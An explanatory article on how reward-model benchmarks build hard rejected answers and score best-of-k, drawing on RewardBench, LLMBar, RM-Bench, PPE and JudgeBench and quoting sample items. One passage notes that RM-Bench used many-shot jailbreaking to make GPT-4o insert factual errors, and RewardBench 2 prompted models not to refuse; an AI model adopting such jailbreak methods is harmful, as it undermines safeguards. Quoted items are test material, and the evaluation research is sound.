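# Building hard rejected answers for reward-model benchmarks, and scoring them best-of-k

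## How reward models are tested and what a rejected answer is for

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score meant to track how good the answer is. Developers usually build one from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They add a small layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single number, then train the result on judgements of which of two answers is better. The score stands in for the quality of an answer to an open question, which nobody can write down as a formula.

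Benchmarks for reward models check whether a model scores better answers above worse ones. Each item has a prompt, an answer the builders labelled better (the chosen answer), and one or more they labelled worse (the rejected answers, or negatives). The reward model passes the item if it gives the chosen answer the highest score. Good answers are fairly easy to get. Most of the difficulty in building a benchmark is in the rejected answers, because they largely determine how meaningful a pass is.

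### What the scores are used for

The simplest use is best-of-N sampling. A language model generates N answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to one prompt $x$, the reward model $r$ scores each of them, and the user sees only the winner:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_i)$$

Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged and does the extra work when answering, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *C2* (2026) presents a reward model of the same name and tests it this way on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When C2 picked from answers by the small open model Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 43.9% with 4 answers to pick from, 46.5% with 8 and 47.5% with 16. A competing reward model reached 44.4% when picking from 16 answers by the same language model. A larger N takes more computing time. It makes the set more likely to contain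 a good answer, but also more likely to contain a bad answer that the reward model overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, also describes this risk.

Reinforcement learning, the other main use, does change the language model, which researchers call the policy while it is in training. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the classic algorithm, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates what score to expect. Training then makes the words of an answer more likely if the score beat the estimate and less likely if it fell short. To limit the change, PPO stops pushing a word's probability further once it has moved past a set margin in the intended direction, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts away from a frozen copy of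 the starting model. This process repeats over thousands of batches or more, so a consistent error in the reward model can affect the policy many times.

### Why only score differences matter

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

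$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 gives a 50% probability that the chosen answer is preferred, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which widens the gap in favour of the chosen answer and has the largest effect on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

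The formula contains the two scores only as a difference, so any amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt cancels when added to both. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that this leaves every comparison between answers to the same prompt, every best-of-N choice and every pairwise accuracy figure unchanged. A reward model could score all answers to cooking questions ten points above all answers to algebra questions, and a benchmark that compares answers to one prompt at a time would not detect this.

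The cancellation fails when someone pools answers to different prompts and keeps the highest-scoring share, for instance as training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by subtracting from each score the average score of separate reference answers to the same prompt, which leaves the order within every prompt unchanged. They then kept the top 30% of the pool. The subtraction lowered the human helpfulness ratings of the kept answers for all six reward models in their main test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. So a reward model can score every chosen answer above its rejected one and still be a poor filter for a dataset that mixes prompts.

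### One item, and three ways to build it

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a geometry item that shows the procedure. The prompt asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The chosen answer concludes that it is acute and scalene. One rejected answer follows similar steps but claims that 80° is greater than 90° and concludes that the triangle is obtuse.

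The reward model scores the prompt with the chosen answer, then the same prompt with the rejected answer. If the scores are 2.1 and 0.4, the model passes because the chosen answer scored higher. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap of 1.7 means a probability of about 85% that the chosen answer is preferred, but the usual scoring ignores the size of the gap, so 0.41 against 0.40 would count just as much. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher, and random scores get 50%.

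Now take another prompt from the same benchmark, which asks for the basic differences between Test cricket and one-day cricket. Suppose the chosen answer explains in clear prose that a Test lasts up to five days and gives each side two innings, while a one-day match gives each side one innings of 50 overs. A builder could set any of these against it:

- **Off-topic:** a well-written account of how one-day cricket became popular on television.
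- **Visibly sloppy:** the correct differences, but misspelled, in fragments, and breaking off mid-sentence.
- **Fluent with one false fact:** a near copy of the chosen answer in which each side bats four times in a Test.

The three pairs share a prompt and a chosen answer, but each rejected answer tests something different. Rejecting the television history requires comparing the answer with the question, but no knowledge of innings. A spelling checker could reject the sloppy answer without using the question at all. Only the false fact requires knowledge of cricket, and the reward model must also be sensitive enough to a single detail for that knowledge to affect the score. One rejected answer in RewardBench 2 contains a similar error, with both teams playing at least four innings each in a Test. A reward model that scored only polish would always get the sloppy pair right but do no better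 than chance on the other two.

The answer with the false fact is called a hard negative because it is worse on the tested quality but otherwise like the chosen answer. The sloppy answer is an easy negative in a test of knowledge, but a good item in a test for careless writing.

### RewardBench and its successor

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first benchmark made for comparing reward models in general. Its core is 2,985 pairs in four sections: Chat (358), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431). A fifth section reuses older preference datasets and counts half as much as each of the others in the final score.

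The rejected answers vary a great deal. Many Chat pairs set a strong language model's answer against a weak one's, such as GPT-4 Turbo's against the far smaller Alpaca 7B's. In the programming items of Reasoning, the rejected code has a bug and may differ from the correct code by only a word or two. Chat Hard draws mostly on LLMBar, an earlier collection designed to fool language models acting as judges. In LLMBar's "Neighbor" pairs, the rejected answer responds to a similar but different prompt, so it looks good until one checks it against the original prompt.

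The results are consistent with the cricket example. The reward model Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9% on Chat and 31.3% on the Neighbor pairs. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a chat model whose scores Lambert and colleagues derived from its answer probabilities, scored 57.3% on Chat and 83.6% on Neighbor. The two sets differ in their prompts as well as their rejected answers, so this is not a controlled comparison. But difficult prompts alone should only lower a reward model's score towards 50%. Starling-RM-34B scored far below that, so something about the rejected answers usually led it to score them higher than the correct ones.

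Malik and colleagues, a team that overlaps with RewardBench's, released RewardBench 2 in 2025. It appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026 (the conference site lists it as *RewardEval*). About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, whereas RewardBench reused prompts from existing tests. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one chosen and three rejected answers, and the reward model passes only if it scores the chosen answer above all three. Random scores therefore pass 25% of the time. The last column of the table gives the results of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in the paper.

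| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected answers | Top model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors, often subtle ones deep in the text | 84.6 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | They break an explicit rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | They reach a wrong result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that calls for a refusal | 96.7 |
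| Focus | 495 | They miss the question, often by answering a slightly different one | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong where several right answers exist, as with naming a color of the rainbow | 81.2 |

A typical Focus item asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. Its rejected answers instead discuss the effects on postwar diplomacy, the environmental damage and the shift in American public opinion. Ties has its own scoring, in which every right answer should outscore every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the spread among the right answers. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" when both are right can therefore lose credit. The final score is a plain average over the six domains, so the 102 prompts in Ties have as much weight as the 495 in Focus.

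Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The ranking of models depends on the kind of fault being tested. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting model on two collections of preference data, Tulu and Skywork. The best model trained on Tulu scored 74.3% on Factuality and 71.3% on Focus, while the best trained on Skywork scored 62.9% and 93.7%. The Skywork model would lead by 22 points on a benchmark made only of off-topic rejected answers, and the Tulu model would lead by 11 on one that tested only for false facts.

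### Best-of-k scoring is not best-of-N sampling

The four-answer format is easy to confuse with best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues use "Best-of-N" both for the sampling method and, in a table, for benchmarks that offer more than two answers per prompt. Writing k for the benchmark avoids this confusion. Best-of-k accuracy is the share of prompts on which the one chosen answer outscores all k−1 rejected ones.

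In best-of-k scoring, the answers are fixed in advance, and the benchmark's builders make sure that exactly one is right. In best-of-N sampling, a single policy generates new answers, and any number of them may be right. If all N are right or all are wrong, the reward model's choice cannot affect whether the chosen answer is correct. If several are right, choosing any of them counts as a success. When Malik and colleagues ran best-of-N sampling with 16 answers per prompt, they used a weaker language model to write the answers, because stronger ones got so many right that the choice was a poor test of the reward model.

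Researchers measure how well a reward model ranks answers separately from how well it works in selection and training. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), for example, tests a new reward model on ranking benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, and then in best-of-N selection and policy training.

### Where benchmark builders disagree

Benchmark builders disagree about where the faults in rejected answers should come from. They can add faults deliberately, by editing a good answer or instructing a language model to include an error, or they can collect the mistakes that models make while trying to answer well. RewardBench 2 does both in its Factuality domain. Builders also disagree about whether to compare two answers or many. A pair can isolate a single difference, while a larger set makes it harder to pick the right answer by chance.

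The remaining dispute is over how close a rejected answer should be to the chosen one. If the two are too different, the item no longer distinguishes between good reward models. *ToolRM* (2025) describes rebuilding a benchmark of function calls, the commands a language model uses to operate other software, partly because its wrong calls were "too trivial" for powerful reward models. If the answers are too similar, it becomes unclear whether the label is correct. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags an item in RewardBench 2 where the chosen answer and the top-scoring rejected answer are both copycat recipes for a burger sauce. The chosen one is longer, with more tips and a note that the recipe is unofficial, but it is hard to see what makes the shorter one wrong.

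## The case for writing the faults in

An induced error is one that a builder puts into an answer on purpose. The main argument for using induced errors is that when someone breaks a correct answer, there is little doubt that the original should be labeled as better. Two answers collected from models can be equally good. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) quotes a pair from an older preference dataset in which the prompt asks for any question with a yes-or-no answer. The answers are "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?", and the dataset labels the first as better.

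In two older collections, human judges agreed with one another on only 66% and 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. In LLMBar, which Zeng and colleagues built, experts agreed with one another on 94% of 80 sampled pairs. Planted faults explain only part of the difference. LLMBar also has 100 pairs that Zeng and colleagues took from existing datasets, then filtered and rewrote by hand. The experts agreed on 18 of the 20 pairs sampled from these, and on 57 of the 60 with planted faults, so careful cleaning can give collected pairs a fairly clear label too.

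Planting a fault can produce two answers that differ in only one respect, which cleaning two separately written answers cannot do. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows this with three answers about the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to the correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66. Because the texts are otherwise identical, the added clause clearly affected the score far more than the error did. If different people had written the answers, nobody could say which of the many differences had changed the score.

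Good models also make some mistakes too rarely to supply many examples. Malik and colleagues found that the great majority of recent models refuse when they should, so some rejected answers in the Safety domain of RewardBench 2 come from models instructed not to refuse. In the Factuality domain, reward models found unprompted errors harder to spot, but using only those would have limited the number of items. The shortage should get worse as models improve, at least for the questions people ordinarily ask.

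### Answering a slightly different question

For 319 of LLMBar's 419 pairs, Zeng and colleagues set out to find or write a rejected answer that looks good but does not do what the prompt asks. The largest subset, Neighbor, has 134 pairs. Its recipe starts with a prompt $I$ from a dataset $D$. A program converts each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the similarity of two prompts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It then picks the most similar prompt that stays below a limit $\epsilon$:

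$$I' = \arg\max_{I'' \in D,\ \mathrm{sim}(I, I'') < \epsilon} \mathrm{sim}(I, I'')$$

The limit is meant to exclude rewordings of the original prompt, whose answers would also be right for the original. A weak model, a version of LLaMA-7B, writes the chosen answer to the original prompt. The rejected answer is the dataset's own answer to the neighbouring prompt. A stronger model or a person wrote it, so it tends to read better.

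The original prompt for one item asked for the surface area of a cube with side length 4. The neighbouring prompt asked how to calculate the surface area of any cube, and the dataset's answer explained a method and gave the formula 6s². LLaMA-7B answered the original prompt with "144".

Four judges based on ChatGPT then compared the two answers in each candidate pair in both orders, and Zeng and colleagues discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. The cube pair passed this filter, but when they checked it by hand, they found that the chosen answer was wrong too and changed it from 144 to 96. In the finished item, the chosen answer is just "96" and the rejected answer is two sentences ending in a formula.

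One flaw remains in the rejected answer: it describes the method as multiplying the side "by itself twice", which does not match 6s². The item is meant to test whether an answer does what the prompt asks, but a reward model could in principle pass it by noticing this error. The two answers also differ greatly in length. Neighbor is deliberately designed without controls for such differences, because the polish of the wrong answer is part of the test.

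GPTInst (92 pairs) uses GPT-4 to write the neighbouring prompt instead of searching for one. The new prompt's correct answer must resemble the original's but be wrong for the original prompt. For a question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry", for instance, GPT-4 wrote one about "bigger fish to fry", and ChatGPT's explanation of that familiar idiom became the rejected answer. This method gives the builder more control over the change but produces less variety, since GPT-4 tended to swap one phrase for a related one. Zeng and colleagues also tried using ChatGPT to write the altered prompts, but it failed almost every time.

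For GPTOut (47 pairs), Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the original prompt and asked it to write an unhelpful answer that looked helpful. Most attempts were either correct or obviously bad. In one bad attempt, GPT-4 explained that 4/16 equals 1/4 because the number 4 was playing hide and seek in the fraction. One attempt they kept answered a request for a nickname with "Nickname". They wrote the remaining 46 pairs, the Manual subset, themselves. One of these asks what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The chosen answer says only that there was an independence referendum, while the rejected one gives a paragraph of background on Catalonia and never mentions the vote.

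Early reward models did badly on these pairs. Two from the AlpacaFarm project got 68% and 70% of the cleaned-up collected pairs right, but averaged only 31% and 38% over the four adversarial subsets. The scores are low partly because the filter removed the pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right. A plain ChatGPT judge scored 32% on what was left, and a reward model with similar preferences would also score low. Of the two AlpacaFarm models, the one trained on labels from language models did worse on three of the four subsets than the one trained on human labels. Scores below 50% on LLMBar therefore show that a reward model shares a weakness with the judges in the filter, but they don't measure how often it would prefer an off-topic answer in ordinary use.

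Comparisons between the subsets are more useful. Lambert and colleagues, who reused LLMBar in RewardBench, report these accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 67.9 | 77.2 | 66.0 | 69.6 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 83.6 | 62.0 | 46.8 | 71.7 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 31.3 | 39.1 | 76.6 | 47.8 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 71.6 | 25.0 | 51.1 | 47.8 |

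Starling-RM-34B did well on rejected answers that GPT-4 had written to be unhelpful and badly on those that fitted another prompt, and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat did the reverse. A builder who knows how each fault was introduced can use such scores to diagnose a model's weaknesses, but only up to a point. Neighbor and GPTInst have the same kind of fault, an answer to a different question, but Tulu-2-DPO-13B scored 47 points lower on one than on the other. Something besides the type of fault must matter, perhaps who wrote the rejected answers or how close the two prompts were.

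RewardBench 2 applies the same idea in its Focus domain. A language model slightly changes a real user's prompt, other models answer the changed versions, and three of those answers become the rejected ones. This method produced the off-topic answers to the atomic-bomb question. Malik and colleagues checked by hand that the method worked, but did not check every item. Being able to skip those checks is an advantage of induced errors, but it depends on the changed prompt being different enough from the original. Zeng and colleagues had to remove or repair pairs in which the rejected answer also suited the original prompt.

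Focus is also much easier than LLMBar. It has no filter that keeps only confusing pairs, and 17 of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list scored above 90% on it. Some strong general-purpose models did worse than small specialized ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.5% as a judge, while the best 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 98.4%.

### Asking a model to get facts wrong

An off-topic answer can be entirely true, so testing knowledge requires answers that are on topic but contain false statements. The easiest way to get them is to ask a model for them. For part of the Factuality domain, Malik and colleagues had models answer real users' questions with a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's question) telling them to make subtle factual errors.

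This method gives the builder less certainty than the general argument for induced errors suggests. The model chooses which facts to change, so the builder knows that the answer should contain an error but not where it is, or whether the model followed the instruction. An answer written without the instruction may also be wrong. Malik and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o label every answer of both kinds as accurate or inaccurate, and built the four-answer sets from those labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set. The researchers discarded the items on which the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total. The final set contains 269 cases with instructed errors and 213 with natural ones.

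Two language models can share a false belief, and agreement between them would not reveal it. Malik and colleagues did only spot checks themselves. It is also hard to get a model to produce a subtle error on request. In one rejected answer to their question about Test and one-day cricket, Test cricket has a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. The published example does not indicate whether the model was told to err, but even a reader who knows little about cricket could suspect this error.

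### Changing a few words of a correct answer

Editing a fault into a correct answer gives the builder the most control. RewardBench's 984 programming pairs, 164 in each of six languages, are the clearest example. The bug is often only one or two tokens (words or word fragments) long. For example, writing `<` instead of `<=` can make a loop stop one step early. The two programs in such a pair don't differ in topic or style, and anyone can confirm the fault by running both. These pairs make up about two thirds of the benchmark's Reasoning section, where models' accuracy ranged from 35% to 97%.

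A builder can do the same with prose, though it takes more care. Suppose the cube question is meant to test whether a reward model can identify the correct number of faces on a cube. The correct answer is: "A cube has six faces. Each face has an area of 4 × 4 = 16, so the surface area is 6 × 16 = 96."

A builder who changes "six" to "eight" has to carry the false claim through to the end: "A cube has eight faces. Each face has an area of 4 × 4 = 16, so the surface area is 8 × 16 = 128." If only that word changes, the answer claims eight faces but still multiplies by 6 and gets 96. A reward model could reject that answer by detecting the contradiction, which requires no knowledge of cubes, and some readers would forgive the error because 96 is correct.

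Now the builder checks that this is the only fault. The result must be wrong for the question asked, and it is, since the correct answer is 96, not 128. Every step must follow from the false claim, and 8 × 16 is indeed 128. If the edited answer had said 118, a reward model could have rejected it for bad multiplication. A word-by-word comparison shows three changes, all due to the number of faces, and the rejected answer is only a few characters longer than the chosen one. Finally, someone who has not seen the label compares the two answers and should pick the one with six faces. If a reward model passes this item, it has either used the number of faces or worked out the area.

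Edits can leave traces that are harder to see than a wrong product. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, avoided synthetic edits when they made training data for reward models that score each step of a solution, because they feared the model would learn to recognize superficial signs of editing. Instead they took a later step from the same solution and presented it too early, as the next step. This adds a fault without any new text, and it expanded about 26,000 training pairs to roughly 220,000. The label is less certain to be correct than in the cube example, however, because a step that comes too early may still be true.

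### One fault in three styles

Liu and colleagues went further and varied the style of the answers independently of the fault. Their benchmark, RM-Bench, covers chat, safety, mathematics and programming. For the chat items, they had GPT-4o write a correct answer, then used many-shot jailbreaking to get it to insert factual errors. This method fills a long prompt with examples of behaviour the model would normally avoid. People then checked that the chosen answer was correct and that the rejected one contained the error. Of 519 starting prompts, 183 passed this check, and the finished benchmark lists 129. For the mathematics and programming items, GPT-4o answered each prompt several times, and Liu and colleagues kept one right and one wrong attempt, so these faults are natural errors.

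GPT-4o's usual answers are long and use Markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, bold type and bullet points. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the markup to get a detailed plain version, then summarize that to get a concise one. Doing this to both answers gives three chosen and three rejected versions per prompt, and so nine comparisons:

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed with Markdown |
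|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the normal cells both answers have the same style. In the easy cells the correct answer is the longer or more heavily formatted one, so a preference for that style helps. In the hard cells the same preference favours the wrong answer. If $A_{ij}$ is the share of prompts on which the chosen answer in style $i$ outscores the rejected answer in style $j$, with the styles numbered in the order of the table, then

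$$\text{Easy} = \frac{A_{21}+A_{31}+A_{32}}{3}, \qquad \text{Normal} = \frac{A_{11}+A_{22}+A_{33}}{3}, \qquad \text{Hard} = \frac{A_{12}+A_{13}+A_{23}}{3}$$

The overall figure is a matrix score, the average of all nine cells. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. Four of their results, in percent, are:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
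| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Skywork's model had the highest average, but it did slightly worse than chance in the hard cells. Its hard accuracy was 28.4% on mathematics and 30.7% on programming. The normal and hard cells use the same answers presented differently, so the 28-point drop between them comes from the presentation. Pairs from unrelated sources could not support that conclusion.

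The last two rows of the table suggest that the gap between easy and hard accuracy measures resistance to style better than hard accuracy alone, which is what Liu and colleagues use. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same in all three kinds of cell. BTRM-Qwen2-7B and SOLAR have almost the same average, but BTRM-Qwen2-7B did 56 points better when the correct answer had the richer style, while SOLAR did 12 points better when it had the plainer one. SOLAR's high hard score therefore comes partly from a bias toward plainer answers.

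The control over style is not perfect either. Among the detailed chat answers without markup, the rejected ones average 406 tokens and the chosen ones 351, perhaps because inserting errors added text. A reward model that prefers longer answers is therefore at a disadvantage even in a normal cell. In mathematics, where GPT-4o wrote both answers as ordinary attempts, the averages are 504 and 500. The concise chat answers average only about 40 tokens, and a pair is a valid test only if the subtle error survives the summary.

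### Editing the transcripts of agents

Agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The full transcript of an agent's run is longer than a single answer because it includes the user's messages, the agent's replies, each tool call and what the tool returned. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built Plan-RewardBench from 1,171 pairs of these transcripts. About 70% of the transcripts are unaltered runs by various agents, 22% come from edits by a language model, and 8% from fixed rules.

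A rule might drop one of the user's constraints, introduce a budget mistake, swap one item for a similar one, or make the agent repeat a failed call unchanged. A language model edits the transcripts that a panel of judges scored highest. It must introduce one chosen failure by changing only the text that the agent shows the user, and keep the style close to the original. All tool calls and results stay as recorded. For example, if a user planning a trip lowers the budget halfway through, the agent in the edited transcript might keep recommending hotels by the old limit.

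Wang and colleagues discard an altered transcript if it unintentionally contradicts a recorded tool result, changes what the user asked for, or can be identified by its length or formatting. The first rule guards against the problem in the cube example, where a careless edit made the answer contradict itself. Such contradictions are harder to avoid in a transcript, because a changed sentence on page one can conflict with a search result on page five.

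Three judge models then rate each candidate transcript from 1 to 5, and the median is its score. If the ratings differ by 2 or more, or if the judges disagree about a serious fault, the case gets a second review, and Wang and colleagues drop it if it is still unclear. A separate comparison of the two transcripts has to confirm the label. Two people also judged 291 pairs independently. Their agreement ranged from a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for refusals, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge models are less independent than the people, since GPT-5 made the small edits and the closely related GPT-5.1 was one of the judges.

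In six of the benchmark's seven groups, the average lengths of chosen and rejected transcripts are within about 5% of each other, so a judge can learn little from length. In the other group, 51 pairs about refusals, the rejected transcripts are almost twice as long. The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0% over the seven groups, and the best reward model that gives a single score averaged 69.2%. On the hardest planning tasks with several user turns, GPT-5 got 45.8%, below chance. These figures combine altered and unaltered transcripts, so they do not show how difficult the edits alone are. Wang and colleagues used the edits and rules to cover a wider range of failures, and took most of their material from unaltered runs to keep the mix realistic.

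## The case for collecting mistakes models make on their own

Some benchmark builders use only mistakes that models make on their own, because those are the mistakes reward models have to catch in practice. In best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, a reward model scores answers from a policy that is answering as well as it can. If that policy tends to drop a minus sign partway through a long calculation, the reward model needs to catch that error. A planted error, such as saying that a cube has eight faces, also tests knowledge, but few policies would make it.

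Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, object to forcing errors by altering a good answer or changing the prompt. They argue that this biases what errors look like and how they come about, so the resulting pairs do not represent what a reward model scores during training. They prefer "unforced" errors, which models make without being asked to.

Results from a benchmark with planted errors support their worry. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models for formal mathematical proofs, uses five strategies for making a proof wrong. The judge model CompassJudger-14B got 2% of pairs right when the wrong proof was verbose and 100% when it contained injected Python code. Claude Opus 4.5 got 60% and 72% on the same two types. Which model scores higher therefore depends on the type of error the builder chooses. Natural errors were harder than induced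 ones in RewardBench 2's Factuality domain, and Malik and colleagues took this as a sign that reward models are good at noticing induced errors.

### Sampling answers and checking them

Natural errors can't be ordered in advance, so builders generate many answers and look for the bad ones:

1. Choose prompts whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result.
2. Have a language model answer each prompt many times, with some randomness so that the answers vary.
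3. Run the checker to label every answer right or wrong.
4. Drop the prompts on which all the answers are right or all are wrong.
5. For each remaining prompt, draw a right answer as the chosen one and one or more wrong answers as the rejected ones.

Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at the earlier question about a cube with side length 4. It gets the correct surface area, 96, in thirteen of them. In two it calculates the volume instead and gives 64, and in one it miscalculates 6 × 16 as 86. The builder can use these answers to make a pair, or an item with one chosen and three rejected answers, without deciding what the mistakes should be.

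### PPE: 32 answers to every prompt

Frick and colleagues used this method for the correctness part of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), with prompts from five established tests. The last two columns give the percentage of right-wrong pairs that each of two reward models ordered correctly.

| Test | Subject | How the checker works | Athene-RM-70B | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B |
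|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | Compares the chosen option | 77 | 64 |
| MATH | Mathematics | Compares results with a symbolic solver | 79 | 70 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Compares the chosen option | 59 | 57 |
| MBPP-Plus | Python programming | Runs test cases | 68 | 52 |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | Applies the test's own checks | 62 | 61 |

Four fairly small models wrote the answers: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9b-it, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Each model answered up to 500 prompts per test, with 32 answers per prompt. All 32 answers to a prompt in the benchmark come from the same model, as they would in best-of-N sampling. With this many attempts, the model can produce varied answers, including some that a reward model might overrate.

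Frick and colleagues dropped the prompts with only right or only wrong answers, and most of those on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of answers were right. The lower limit guards against lucky guesses. A model can pick the correct option in a multiple-choice question after nonsensical reasoning, which would make a poor chosen answer. They then sampled up to 128 prompts per model from each test. The finished set has 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers. To measure pairwise accuracy, they drew five pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the 32 answers to each prompt.

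The models made these errors on their own, but Frick and colleagues did adjust the prompts. Some models gave nearly identical answers to the programming tasks every time, so the researchers asked for comments explaining each part of the code, which produced more variety. They also told models answering IFEval prompts that following every instruction was extremely important. A policy in ordinary use might not get such instructions.

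Natural errors can still have a recognizable style, such as being longer than correct answers. Frick and colleagues included a baseline that prefers the longer answer, and it got only 31% of the MBPP-Plus pairs right. Preferring the shorter answer would therefore get about 69% right, better than all but one of the reward models and judges they list for that test.

Difficulty also depends on which model wrote the answers. Frick and colleagues measured how well each reward model separated right from wrong answers on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Athene-RM-70B scored 0.71 on answers by Gemma and by Llama, 0.67 on those by Claude 3 Haiku and 0.65 on those by GPT-4o-mini. The prompts differed between the models, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the researchers' expectation that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to recognize.

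### JudgeBench: right and wrong answers from one model

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write both answers in each pair. With several models, a weak model's mistakes might have been too obvious, and a judge could have relied on differences in style. Language models also tend to favour their own writing when they judge. Tan and colleagues expected a further benefit, because a model that answers a question correctly only some of the time should also have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

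The questions come from MMLU-Pro, the reasoning and mathematics sections of LiveBench, and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. The automatic checkers sometimes rejected a correct solution because of its format. Such a solution would make a bad negative, because its format is the only thing wrong with it. Tan and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o-mini extract and check each solution, and removed those on which it disagreed with the automatic checker. They ended up with 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming.

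The best of the five reward models Tan and colleagues tested got 64.3% right. On the programming pairs, four of the five got exactly 50% and the other got 55%. Yet the strongest models had scored up to 97% on RewardBench's mathematics and programming pairs, which include the planted bugs of one or two tokens. The source of the errors can explain only part of this gap, because contest problems are harder and Tan and colleagues suspect that some reward models had trained on data used in RewardBench.

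Scores for judges need a different baseline. Tan and colleagues showed each pair to a judge in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that flipped a coin each time would be right both times on 25% of pairs. GPT-4o's 50.9% with a simple prompt is therefore well above chance, although they describe it as no better than random guessing. A reward model scores each answer separately, so its baseline is still 50%.

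Tan and colleagues also had models answer the questions themselves, to see whether judging is easier than solving. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and, with a more elaborate prompt, judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. The filter had removed the questions that GPT-4o always or never solved, which would pull its solving rate towards the middle however well it judged. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not used to write the pairs, also had similar rates, solving 64.6% and judging 64.3% correctly. GPT-4o's two rates differed more within individual subjects. In mathematics it judged 75% correctly and solved 59%, while in programming it judged 60% correctly and solved 74%.

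Using a single author puts that author at a disadvantage. To measure this, Tan and colleagues repeated the process with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got 270 pairs:

| Judge | Pairs by GPT-4o (%) | Pairs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3 | 44.8 |

As a judge, Claude led GPT-4o by about 8 points on pairs generated by GPT-4o and trailed it by about 9 on pairs generated by Claude. GPT-4o did not score lower on its own pairs than on Claude's, probably because Claude's were harder overall. A benchmark whose pairs all come from one model is therefore a poor way to compare that model with other judges. The same might be true of reward models built from that model, though Tan and colleagues did not test this.

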